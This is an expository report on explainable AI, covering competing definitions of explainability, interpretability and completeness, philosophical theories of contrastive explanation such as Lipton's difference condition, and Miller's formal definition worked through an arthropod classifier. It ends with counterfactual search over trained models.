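# Explainable and interpretable AI: contrastive explanation and the trade-off with completeness

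## What explainable, interpretable and complete mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers first worked on this problem in the era of expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by specialists. Interest faded, then returned when organisations began using machine learning for decisions about loans, diagnoses, jobs and bail. People don't write the rules of a machine-learning system, and they usually can't work them out by inspecting the trained system.

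There are two main ways to help somebody understand an AI system. One is to answer their question about a particular output, such as why the system refused a loan rather than granting it. The other is to describe what happens inside the system in words they already know. Somebody may have either kind of account and still be unable to predict what the system will do with the next applicant. Some researchers therefore also ask for completeness, the extent to which an account lets people anticipate the system's behaviour across many situations. These aims conflict, and the debate about them is harder to follow because writers use "explainable" and "interpretable" in several incompatible senses.

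### Trained models and their parameters

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2018) describes how most machine-learning systems in practical use are built. Developers collect many examples that each pair an input with the right output, such as a CT scan with a note of whether the patient had a tumour. A learning algorithm uses these examples to produce a model, which is software that computes outputs for new inputs. The inputs often consist of features, which are measured properties of the case. A credit model might use an applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments. A decision rule then turns the output into an action. For example, a spam filter might delete every message whose predicted chance of being spam exceeds a threshold.

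What training fixes are the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it gets from input to output. The simplest case is a linear model, which computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are the features and the parameters are the weights w and the constant b. This looks like a model that anyone could read, since a positive weight means that the feature pushes the score up. Lipton warns against taking even that for granted. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may come out positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. (Presumably the people most at risk are also the likeliest to get vaccinated, so that vaccination stands in for frailty when the model has no other sign of it.) A reader who looked at that one number might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

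The problem is much worse with neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which combines results from the layer before, so most of the parameters act on intermediate quantities that have no name. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular design for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need more than 300 years to check one answer, and today's language models are far larger.

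Checking that a model's outputs are right does not help much either. Lipton imagines training data in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier could learn from it to call every orange object a basketball and still score well on test images from the same source. Its users would have no warning until someone gave it an image of another orange object, such as a pumpkin.

### Why-questions, facts and foils

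People who want an output explained usually ask why. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and complained that most XAI researchers had relied on their own intuitions of a good explanation. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Following the philosopher Bromberger, he treats a why-question as a yes-or-no question with "why" in front of it. Someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse the loan?" is adding "why" to "Did the bank refuse the loan?" and assuming that the answer to that second question is yes.

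That analysis leaves out what the asker is comparing the outcome with. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door might want to know why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. Miller borrows two terms from Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science. The fact is the outcome that occurred, and the foil is the alternative the asker has in mind. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to do either. Most authors Miller surveys hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not, though the claim has opponents.

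Some writers call the foil a counterfactual, which is unfortunate because the word already has a different meaning in theories of causation. Miller distinguishes the two. To test whether a low income caused a refusal, one imagines a higher income and asks whether the refusal would still have followed. This test changes the cause, whereas the foil is an alternative effect, in this case the approval that the applicant was hoping for. In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a higher income you would have got the loan".

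### One output, three accounts

Miller illustrates most points with an imaginary system that uses five features to sort pictures of arthropods (animals with jointed legs and a hard outer skeleton) into four types.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

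Suppose the system labels a picture Bee, and a user who expected another label asks, "Why Bee rather than Fly?" In *Contrastive Explanation*, a follow-up paper that treats the example formally, Miller (2018) answers that the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. The answer leaves out the legs and eyes because bees and flies have those in common. If the foil is Beetle, the answer also includes the number of eyes. If the foil is Spider, all five features differ, so the contrastive answer is no shorter than a full description of a bee. In Miller's view, an explainer who knew only the number of wings could still give a satisfactory answer by saying that the animal has four wings instead of two.

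A description of the internals might instead list the system's steps: one part counts legs, another looks for a stinger, others deal with the eyes and the wings, and a last step compares the five results with four stored profiles. From this, a reader learns how the system treats every picture, including that the animal's colour plays no part. The parts of this imaginary system are stipulated, but nobody puts a leg counter into a real network, so researchers have to find out whether any group of units behaves like one. Gilpin and colleagues describe one such method, network dissection, which measures how well single units in an image network pick out things that people have labelled in pictures, such as objects, parts, textures and colours.

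The third account is the full rule, which consists of every row of the table plus a line that assigns Unknown to any other combination. In Miller's notation, the output is a function of the five features, so that F(6, yes, 5, yes, 4) = Bee, and likewise for the other three rows. Someone who has this rule can predict the label for any set of feature values, which the contrastive answer does not allow. For example, an animal just like the bee but without the stinger is labelled Unknown, but someone who has heard only that the stinger and the wings separate Bee from Fly might guess either of those labels. So "without the stinger, the label would not have been Bee" is a true counterfactual explanation but a poor reply to the person who asked about flies, because the label changes to Fly only if the wings change as well.

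The full rule also has a gap, because it starts from the feature values and doesn't explain how the system gets from coloured dots to "four wings". If a shadow makes the system count a seventh leg, the rule correctly yields Unknown for seven legs, but nobody could have predicted the miscount from the rule. In the dialogue that Miller wrote for the same system, about a picture labelled Spider, the user asks about this kind of gap. The system says that the animal has eight legs, whereas a beetle has six. The user asks how it arrived at eight, and the system highlights the legs that it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the system replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in the training data had the label Spider. The explanation therefore includes a contrast, an intermediate step and a fact about training.

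### Competing definitions

Which of these accounts makes the system explainable, and which makes it interpretable? It depends on whom one asks.

Gilpin and colleagues define interpretability as the goal of describing a system's internals in a way that humans can understand. The description must be simple enough for the user and use vocabulary the user finds meaningful. They define completeness as the goal of describing the system's operation accurately, and consider an account more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This definition combines accuracy with predictive reach, although they are different things. A list of every parameter and operation in a neural network is always a perfectly complete account, but it would be of no use to a human reader. Gilpin and colleagues call a system "explainable" only if its accounts are both interpretable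 and complete, so a model can be interpretable without being explainable.

Miller treats "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. Both refer to the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, a definition Miller borrows from Biran and Cotton. Explanation is one way to reach that understanding. Another is to build a system whose decisions are easier to understand from the start, so a system could be highly explainable without ever explaining anything. Miller distinguishes this from justification, which means showing that a decision was a good one. A bank could justify a refusal without mentioning how its software reached it.

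Zachary Lipton treats interpretability as several concepts and divides the proposals in the literature into two families, transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, and a model may have it at three levels: a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure has provable properties, such as settling on a single solution. Post hoc explanation draws further information from a trained model, without necessarily showing how it works. People can give reasons for their decisions although nobody can follow the workings of their brains, so they would count as interpretable only in the post hoc sense. Lipton also denies that particular types of model are inherently transparent. A deep enough decision tree, with thousands of yes-or-no branches, can be harder to follow than a compact neural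 network.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) make a more radical suggestion in *What is Interpretability?*. They think the field has conflated explaining with understanding. On one standard account in the philosophy of science, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and observed facts. Replacing one of the laws with a hundred smaller ones that jointly entail it makes the deduction longer and harder to follow, but it is still valid, so it is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the same holds for other standard accounts, and conclude that neural networks are explainable whatever their size. On their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and to interpret an explanation is to turn it into a more understandable one.

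The argument is good within its limits, but it implies that a derivation with ten billion steps counts as an explanation of why a photograph got the label "cat". Hardly anyone who calls for explainable AI wants that. Erasmus and colleagues accept this point, and think that such people are really asking for understandability but calling it by the wrong name.

Official guidance does not settle what explainability and interpretability mean, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) argued that they are distinct requirements. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework the agency is now revising, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means for the user.

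Many people who work in the field use the two terms in almost the opposite way to NIST. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in software that processes human language. The paper lists ten participants from industry and five from universities, but its discussion of limitations counts nine and six. Ten of the 15 connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its internals, though seven said that the two words are interchangeable. The academics varied more in their terms than the practitioners did. A sample this small, recruited through 94 invitations and a referral, can show that specialists disagree but not how common each view is.

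Newer work has mostly added more definitions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that explainability requires interpretability, that interpretability requires explainability, and that the two are the same. Zhong then proposes defining interpretability as how much sense an observer can make of something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) uses "explainability" to mean mathematical unambiguity, which opaque statistical systems can never offer, and concludes that the real goal of XAI must be interpretability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports inconsistent use of the terms in that field too, and takes its own distinction from Zachary Lipton.

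There is some evidence that researchers are also unclear about what they are trying to achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to accomplish. The language model's readings agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be an artefact of misreading. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the sharper accusation that loose terms allow some defenders of the field to change their position when critics press them.

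The arthropod example shows how easily this could happen. A system might answer that the stinger and four wings made the animal a Bee rather than a Fly. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed would call that explainability. NIST would call it interpretability, because it gives the reason for a particular output. Gilpin and colleagues would ask how many other pictures' labels it helps people predict, and might say the system was not yet explainable.

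### One meaning for each word

The rest of this report uses these terms as follows. A contrastive explanation is an answer that gives only what made the difference between fact and foil. An interpretation is a description of a model's internals in terms that its user understands. Completeness is how much of a system's behaviour an account lets people anticipate correctly, and both contrastive explanations and interpretations can be more or less complete. Faithfulness, which is separate from completeness, is how closely the content of an account matches what the model actually computes. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read and follow as it stands, like the arthropod table. A post hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of a model that nobody can read in that way.

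This report mainly contrasts answering a person's question with describing a model's internals, but several of the definitions above don't separate the two. Gilpin and colleagues use explaining a network's processing to mean answering why a particular input leads to a particular output. That question has no foil, and an answer may well describe the internals. Zachary Lipton's distinction between transparency and post hoc explanation doesn't separate them either, since one can produce both contrastive answers and descriptions of internals after training. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify both counterfactual explanations and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, as post hoc methods, and contrast them with models that people can read from the start.

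## The case that explaining means answering a contrastive question

A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered, "Because that is where the money is." Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, traces the example to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. Garfinkel noticed that the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other businesses. Both questions can be asked in the same words, so a listener can't tell from the words alone what would count as an answer.

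Contrastivism is the view that all explanations answer contrastive questions. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen held that every why-question has the underlying form: "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives of which only P came true. If the question is why Adam ate the apple, X might contain other things Adam could have done with it, other fruits he could have eaten, or Satan eating it instead. The right answer depends on which alternatives X contains.

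Germund Hesslow used contrast to explain why people cite one cause of an event over others. Suppose a barn burns down after somebody drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, but people cite the cigarette as the cause. On Hesslow's definition, which Miller quotes, we explain a difference between an object and a reference class of other objects that lack the property in question. If we compare the barn with barns that didn't burn on an ordinary day, the difference is the cigarette. If we compare it with a damp barn in which somebody also dropped a cigarette, the dry hay explains the fire. The psychologist Denis Hilton made the general claim that "one does not explain events per se", but explains why a puzzling event happened in this case and not in some contrasting case.

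Contrastive questions matter for AI because people mostly ask for explanations when they are surprised, having expected one outcome (the foil) and got another (the fact). Miller notes that the foil a person supplies also shows which part of the system they don't understand, so the explainer knows where to start. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, agree that why-questions about a model's behaviour need contrastive answers. They complain that most XAI research has instead produced simplified models of complex ones. They compare these to a do-it-yourself kit, which an expert can use to build an explanation but which doesn't give a lay user one.

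### Four findings about how people explain

Miller's survey of social science had four main findings. People's explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened rather than another. People select one or two causes from a great many. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite statistics. Explanation is also social, in that what an explainer says depends on what they think the listener already believes.

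The most direct experimental support for the contrastive view comes from Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who showed people robots from different categories. They asked some participants to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The describers mentioned significantly more features, while the explainers concentrated on features that distinguished the categories. The explainers' task resembles explaining an image classifier, and the result is good evidence that people leave out what the categories share. It is much weaker evidence for Miller's claim that people request *only* contrastive explanations, because the experimenters set the question and the categories already formed a contrast.

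For selection, Miller relies partly on a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They wrote two versions of a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence that began "If only". Readers of the first version more often undid the choice of route, and readers of the second more often undid the early departure. People asked to identify with the teenager's family instead more often undid something the teenager had done. Hilton later worked out the causal chain behind this story of a few paragraphs and found over 20 events and 30 causes. People pick out a tiny fraction of these and favour the abnormal ones.

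Completing an "if only" sentence isn't quite the same as explaining, but Samland and Waldmann asked about causes directly. In one of their stories, administrative assistants may take pens from a department's cupboard but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and then there are none left. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause as the assistant's. When rule-breaking led to a good outcome, the gap almost disappeared. Hilton suggests that people in such settings take "cause" to mean something like "responsible". If that is right, the explanations people prefer are partly assignments of blame, and a designer who copies how people select explanations will also copy their tendency to assign blame.

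The evidence about probability is less straightforward. Leddo and colleagues found that participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a likelier explanation of Fred's trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry". Two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone, so the participants were mistaken, and their mistake is a poor reason to keep probabilities out of explanations. Miller's better reason is that people aren't satisfied by a statistical generalisation until someone explains the generalisation itself. If a bank tells an applicant that it refuses most people from their postcode, the applicant still wants to know why the postcode matters.

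The social finding explains why we say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, not oxygen in the air. Both were necessary, but the speaker assumes the listener knows that oxygen is present at every launch. Miller also infers that if the explainer's goal is to win trust, a less likely explanation that convinces the listener may serve that goal better than the true cause. Listeners' satisfaction is therefore a bad test of whether an answer is true.

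*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the social side of explanation an even larger role. It argues that several hallmarks of explanation, including some that earlier formal models stipulated, emerge from the dynamics of conversation. Its only other assumption is that "why" and "because" communicate dependence, typically causal dependence. If foils turned out to emerge from conversation in the same way, a theory of explanation wouldn't have to build them in.

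### The difference condition

David Lewis gave the first influential account of how a foil picks out some causes and rules out others. He argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. A contrastive question narrows down that information, because the answer must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Monash had invited him, and that invitation explains the contrast because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. He also went to see good friends, but this does not explain the contrast, because he had good friends in both places and the wish to see them would also have been a cause of going to Oxford.

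Lewis's test gives the wrong answer if Oxford had invited him as well. Peter Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that the Monash invitation would still pass, since it caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it wouldn't explain why he preferred Monash to Oxford. We could try to repair the test by requiring that no cause *of that type* would have led to the foil. This correctly rules out the invitation when both universities sent one, but it also rules it out when only Monash did. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of his going to Oxford, so the repaired test rejects a good explanation.

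Lipton's alternative borrows from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for what only the first case has. The resulting rule is the difference condition:

*To explain why P rather than Q, cite a cause of P for which there was no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.*

Under Lipton's condition, the Monash invitation explains why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford if and only if Oxford did not invite him. The condition depends on what was actually missing, whereas Lewis's depends on what would have caused the foil, the trip to Oxford.

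Lipton acknowledges that the condition depends heavily on the word "corresponding". Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that absence is irrelevant to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. In practice we can usually tell which absence matters, but Lipton had no principled way to specify it. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, think a small amendment to the condition can settle which of the indefinitely many absences belong in an explanation.

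Other cases don't seem to involve a corresponding event at all. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer and one afternoon, so there is no second history that lacks a rise in temperature. Lipton also left open what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways, as they nearly always do.

### Why one need not know all the causes

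The main attraction of the difference condition is that it makes explaining easier. Gijsbers quotes Lipton's example of a night when two plays, *Jumpers* and *Candide*, were on at the same time. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, though it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Whatever made him go out would have been a cause of his seeing either play, so someone can answer the contrastive question without mentioning it or even knowing what it was.

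On Lipton's account, adding a foil helps by making a why-question less vague. When we ask why something happened, we often want to know what would have been different beforehand if it hadn't happened. Without a foil, that question has too many possible answers. If Johnson had not won the race, perhaps he would have trained less, or any one of the other runners would have trained more. Naming a foil reduces the vagueness in two ways. It focuses the question, because "Johnson lost to Christie" is a much more specific supposition than "Johnson lost". It also holds fixed whatever part of the past the fact and the foil have in common, even if the person asking doesn't know what all the common elements are.

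A contrastive answer identifies something that was enough to produce one outcome rather than the other, given everything the two cases share. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". A full deduction of the event from laws and prior conditions would show that it had to happen, but hardly anyone can give one for a real event, such as a trip to Monash.

The full deduction also doesn't always contain what the asker wants. Physics can explain why the mercury rose, but the deduction will usually assume that the glass stayed intact, in which case it can't explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. Or suppose a car is belching black smoke, and its owner has a complete deduction of the smoke. Many of the causes it lists also make the engine run, so the owner might stop the smoke by removing one of them and find that the car no longer starts. The owner needs to know why the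 car is smoking rather than running normally.

I find no reason to doubt the saving in effort, but it has a cost in completeness.

Someone who knows only that Lipton prefers contemporary plays can predict which play he would choose on a night out, but not whether he will go out. The method also works only when fact and foil have similar histories. When they have nothing in common, as with Bee and Spider, considering the foil saves no effort.

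### From the difference condition to a definition

In the follow-up paper on contrastive explanation, Miller turned these ideas into a formal definition that can be applied to a classifier. It builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's structural causal models, which consist of variables and functions that determine some variables from others. A situation is a model together with the outside circumstances that set the remaining variables. In the arthropod system, the picture sets the five features, and the function F determines the label.

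On Halpern and Pearl's account, as Miller summarises it informally, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The events and the outcome both really occurred.
- **AC2.** With some other values for the variables in those events, the outcome would not have occurred.
- **AC3.** The set is minimal, so it contains no irrelevant events.

A partial cause is one or more of the events that together make up a cause. Now take a fact P and a foil Q. A contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, in which X is a set of variables, x gives their actual values and y gives alternative values. The pair has to meet five conditions:

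- **CC1.** X = x is a partial cause of P in the actual situation.
- **CC2.** Q is false in the actual situation.
- **CC3.** There is a hypothetical situation, reached by changing some variables, in which X = y is a partial cause of Q.
- **CC4.** Every variable in X has a different value in x and in y.
- **CC5.** X is maximal: no larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

CC4 is the difference condition in formal dress. CC3 is closer to Lewis, since it concerns what would have caused the foil.

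Let's work through "Why Bee rather than Fly?" The picture shows six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings, and F(6, yes, 5, yes, 4) = Bee. All five values pass CC1, because the label depends on each of them. CC2 holds because the label isn't Fly. For CC3 we need a situation in which the label would be Fly, and the table allows only one: remove the stinger and reduce the wings to two, which gives F(6, no, 5, yes, 2) = Fly. All five values in that row contribute to the label Fly. CC4 then strikes out the legs, the number of eyes and the compound eyes, since these are the same in both rows. That leaves the stinger and the wings. CC5 prevents us from stopping at one of them, so the answer is

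⟨(stinger = yes, wings = 4), (stinger = no, wings = 2)⟩.

The first step works only if we relax AC3, which requires a cause to be minimal. Removing the stinger alone changes the label from Bee to Unknown, so under AC3 the stinger is an actual cause by itself, as is each of the other four features. The stinger and the wings together can be *part* of a cause only if we treat all five features as one large cause. Miller's survey uses the term "sufficient cause" for a cause that meets AC1 and AC2 without being minimal, and the derivation needs causes of this kind.

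CC5 is also stricter than Lipton, who required only *a* difference, and the survey follows Lipton. To explain why a picture was labelled Beetle instead of Spider, Miller writes, it is enough to cite the six legs, although beetles and spiders also differ in their eyes and wings. The two positions are compatible if the definition is used to find every difference and the explainer then chooses which to mention. But a selected answer can mislead, because the same animal with two wings would be Unknown, not a Fly.

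The example is also easy because only one row of the table leads to Fly, which leaves only one way to satisfy CC3. A trained image model would give the label Fly to an enormous number of pictures, and each might yield a different contrastive cause. An algorithm for contrastive answers therefore needs a rule for choosing among these causes.

### Two outcomes or two cases

So far the foil has been an outcome that didn't happen, such as the label Beetle in "Why is this picture labelled Fly rather than Beetle?" But people often compare two things that did happen, as in "Why is picture J labelled Fly while picture K is labelled Beetle?" Answering this question doesn't require imagining a situation, because K is a real picture with that label. J has five eyes and K has two. Both have six legs, so the legs can't explain why the labels differ.

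Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, link contrastive questions to people's reasons for asking them. Some people ask why an object has one property rather than the property they expected, because they want to know where their reasoning failed. Others ask why it has one property rather than an ideal one, because they want to fix something. Comparing it with a second case helps them by showing that the ideal is achievable. In the paper's invented example, cholera breaks out in both Koch City and Miasma City every ten years or so after heavy rain. One rainy summer it strikes only Miasma City, because Koch City has built a sewage system since the last outbreak and Miasma City has not. This answer is useful because the difference is causally relevant and Miasma City could build sewers too. A difference in altitude might have been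 just as real, but Miasma City could not have changed it.

Lipton thought that a comparison between two people is usually a stand-in. When doctors ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, they are really interested in Smith. They would like to compare Smith with a version of Smith who stayed healthy, but they can't observe one, so they use Jones. Gijsbers disagrees and treats comparisons between two people as a very different sort of contrast. Whichever of them is right, the distinction matters in practice for AI, because the choice of stand-in decides the answer. A rejected applicant who compares herself with one successful applicant may learn that her income was too low, and with another that her debts were too high.

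### Do we need a theory of contrast at all?

Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", and that we answer it by explaining P and explaining not-Q. David-Hillel Ruben took a similar view. He first proposed that "P rather than Q" means that P occurred and that its occurring "eclipsed" Q, or roughly, prevented it. On this reading, ordinary theories of explanation can deal with each half. Ruben also called explaining why something occurred "rather than not" a "tedious pleonasm" for explaining why it occurred.

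Lipton takes Temple to propose a two-step method in which we explain the fact, then observe that it ruled out the foil. The method fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness didn't protect Jones. It also fails for outcomes that do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson runs unusually well at high altitude and Christie doesn't. The altitude of the track then explains why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won, if Williams is also an altitude specialist. Yet Johnson's win ruled out a win for either rival, so on the two-step method the altitude should explain both contrasts or neither.

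This refutes the recipe, and the case of Smith and Jones also counts against Ruben's appeal to eclipsing. I'm less sure that it refutes Temple.

 Someone who explains not-Q separately can say that Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones had none, and that is the right answer.

The *Jumpers* example is a better reply. A preference for contemporary plays explains the contrast without explaining the trip to the theatre, whereas Temple and Ruben both make an explanation of P part of any explanation of "P rather than Q", so on their views the contrastive question can never be the easier one. Gijsbers gives a similar example. You see somebody repeatedly sticking a knife into their own hand and ask why. They reply, "Because putting my hand in a fire would be even more painful." This might explain why they are using the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why they are stabbing themselves.

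One proposal of this family survives, Christopher Hitchcock's suggestion that to explain "P rather than Q" is to explain P *while taking for granted that either P or Q happened*. Given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain why he saw that one. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation of P, and that the remaining dispute is about whether the fragment or the full explanation deserves the word "explanation". But Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, doubts that Hitchcock's version is free of contrast. A contrastivist could accept it, since "given that either P or Q" looks much like a way of specifying a foil.

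Ruben therefore has a modest point. A contrastive answer cites ordinary causes, and making sense of it doesn't require a special kind of causation. It does require a rule for choosing among those causes, which two separate explanations don't provide. As Miller complains, a system that answers a contrastive question by giving one full explanation of the fact and another of the foil leaves the user to find the difference.

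Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber raise an objection that is harder to accommodate, because it concerns questions that seem to have no foil. They accept that many why-questions are contrastive, but deny that there is always a hidden "rather than". Someone may simply want to know how a fact came about. They argue that a good answer then has to trace an unbroken causal chain through time, not just pick out one difference. They also describe comparative questions, such as why John and Peter *both* stole something. The asker wants to know what the two cases have in common, which is exactly what the difference condition excludes. Similarly, two applicants with very different finances might ask why the same bank's AI system refused them both.

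Contrastivists have an answer for questions about plain facts. Suppose someone asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every foil we suggest, such as a red flame or no flame. Gijsbers argues that this person is asking for everything that made any difference to the flame, back to the Big Bang, and that nobody can give such an explanation. Giving only the most recent sufficient causes won't help. If I saw a colleague fall past my third-floor window, I would still be baffled after learning that he had been passing the fifth floor a second earlier and that nothing was there to stop him.

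However, the same reasoning applies to contrastive questions. If someone asks why the colleague is falling past the window rather than safely inside, we could answer that he jumped, that he was suicidal, that he had seen no psychiatrist because he distrusted doctors, or that he distrusted them because they had once amputated the wrong leg. Gijsbers accepts that this list has no natural end either, so in everyday life we only get partial answers to both kinds of question.

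In a trained AI model, however, the chain of events from input to output is finite, and the developers can record every step. An unbroken chain of the kind Van Bouwel and Weber ask for therefore exists, at least for that part of the history. But nobody could read ten billion operations, so the case for contrastive answers about AI systems has to rest on what people can use, not on the claim that complete answers are unavailable.

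### Which difference?

People who accept the difference condition still have to decide what it means, and *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how many decisions that involves. The paper uses description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts and rules about individuals and classes. These languages underlie medical terminologies such as SNOMED CT. Everything in such a system is explicit, so the difference condition has to be defined precisely.

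The running example is a company that hires anyone who is both qualified and an AI expert. People count as AI experts if they publish or work in an area of AI. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning, which is an area of AI, and Bob publishes in pure mathematics, which isn't. The contrastive question is why the company hired Alice rather than Bob.

The calculation needs a justification of the fact and a hypothesis for the foil. The justification is a smallest set of known statements that together imply that the company hired Alice. The hypothesis is a smallest set of extra statements that would have made it follow that the company hired Bob, such as that Bob publishes in machine learning. Adding the hypothesis to the relevant known statements gives a justification of the foil. A contrastive explanation is then "the difference" between the two justifications,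 and Mahmood and colleagues try four readings of that phrase.

| Reading of "the difference" | Answer for Alice and Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement that appears in only one justification | Alice is qualified; Alice publishes in machine learning; Bob is qualified; Bob publishes in machine learning | The last statement is false, and nothing marks it as false |
| Lipton's condition taken literally: all the reasons for the fact, plus what was missing for the foil | The hiring rules; Alice is qualified; Alice publishes in machine learning; machine learning is AI; missing: Bob publishes in machine learning | Includes much that isn't a difference |
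| The first reading, sorted into reasons for the fact, true statements about the foil and missing statements | As in the first row, with Bob's publishing in machine learning marked as missing | Still mentions that both are qualified |
| The sorted version, with matching statements removed | Alice publishes in machine learning; missing: Bob publishes in machine learning | Needs a rule for what matches |

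The literal reading can also leave out a fact the answer needs. Another hypothesis for the foil is that mathematics counts as an area of AI. Under the literal reading, the explanation would cite this as what was missing but would not mention that Bob publishes in mathematics, and the answer makes no sense without that fact.

Only the last reading gives the answer most people would give. It treats two statements as matching if swapping the names turns one into the other, as with "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified". (The printed formula keeps a statement if *either* it or its renamed version is missing from the other side, but the worked example comes out right only if *both* must be missing.) This is one narrow way to define Lipton's "corresponding". If Alice had a doctorate and Bob had an equivalent professional qualification, renaming would not match them.

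The last reading doesn't produce a single answer either. Bob would also have got the job if he had *worked* in machine learning, so "Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob doesn't work in it" qualifies too. Mahmood and colleagues prefer answers in which the statements about the foil resemble those about the fact as closely as possible, which favours "Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob doesn't". They show that this preference can conflict with the more usual preference for short answers. In one of their examples, the shortest answer compares Alice-like facts with a single unexplained label, while a longer one compares the two individuals feature by feature.

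Finally, the missing statement may contradict something already known. Suppose that under the company's rules nobody can be both a theorist and an AI expert. Bob's publications in mathematics make him a theorist, so the system can't just add that he publishes in machine learning. Mahmood and colleagues therefore attach a list of conflicts to each explanation, which here contains Bob's work in mathematics. Looking for the explanation with the fewest conflicts can take a lot of computation, and they leave that problem for later.

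## How contrastive answers are computed from a trained model

A trained model would usually produce the foil for a vast number of inputs, so a program that gives contrastive answers has to choose among those inputs or use a method that doesn't need them.

### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

The simplest rule is to choose, from the inputs that would change the model's output, the one closest to the real input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A bank might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have granted the loan if she had earned £45,000.

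The search works like training with the roles swapped. In training, developers hold the examples fixed and adjust the model's weights until the outputs come out right. In a counterfactual search, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output changes. The aim is to find the altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the asker had hoped for, and d measures distance. The first term is large when the output misses the target, and the second is large when x′ is far from x. The program finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ so that missing the target costs more, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The explanation is then the list of features on which x and x′ differ.

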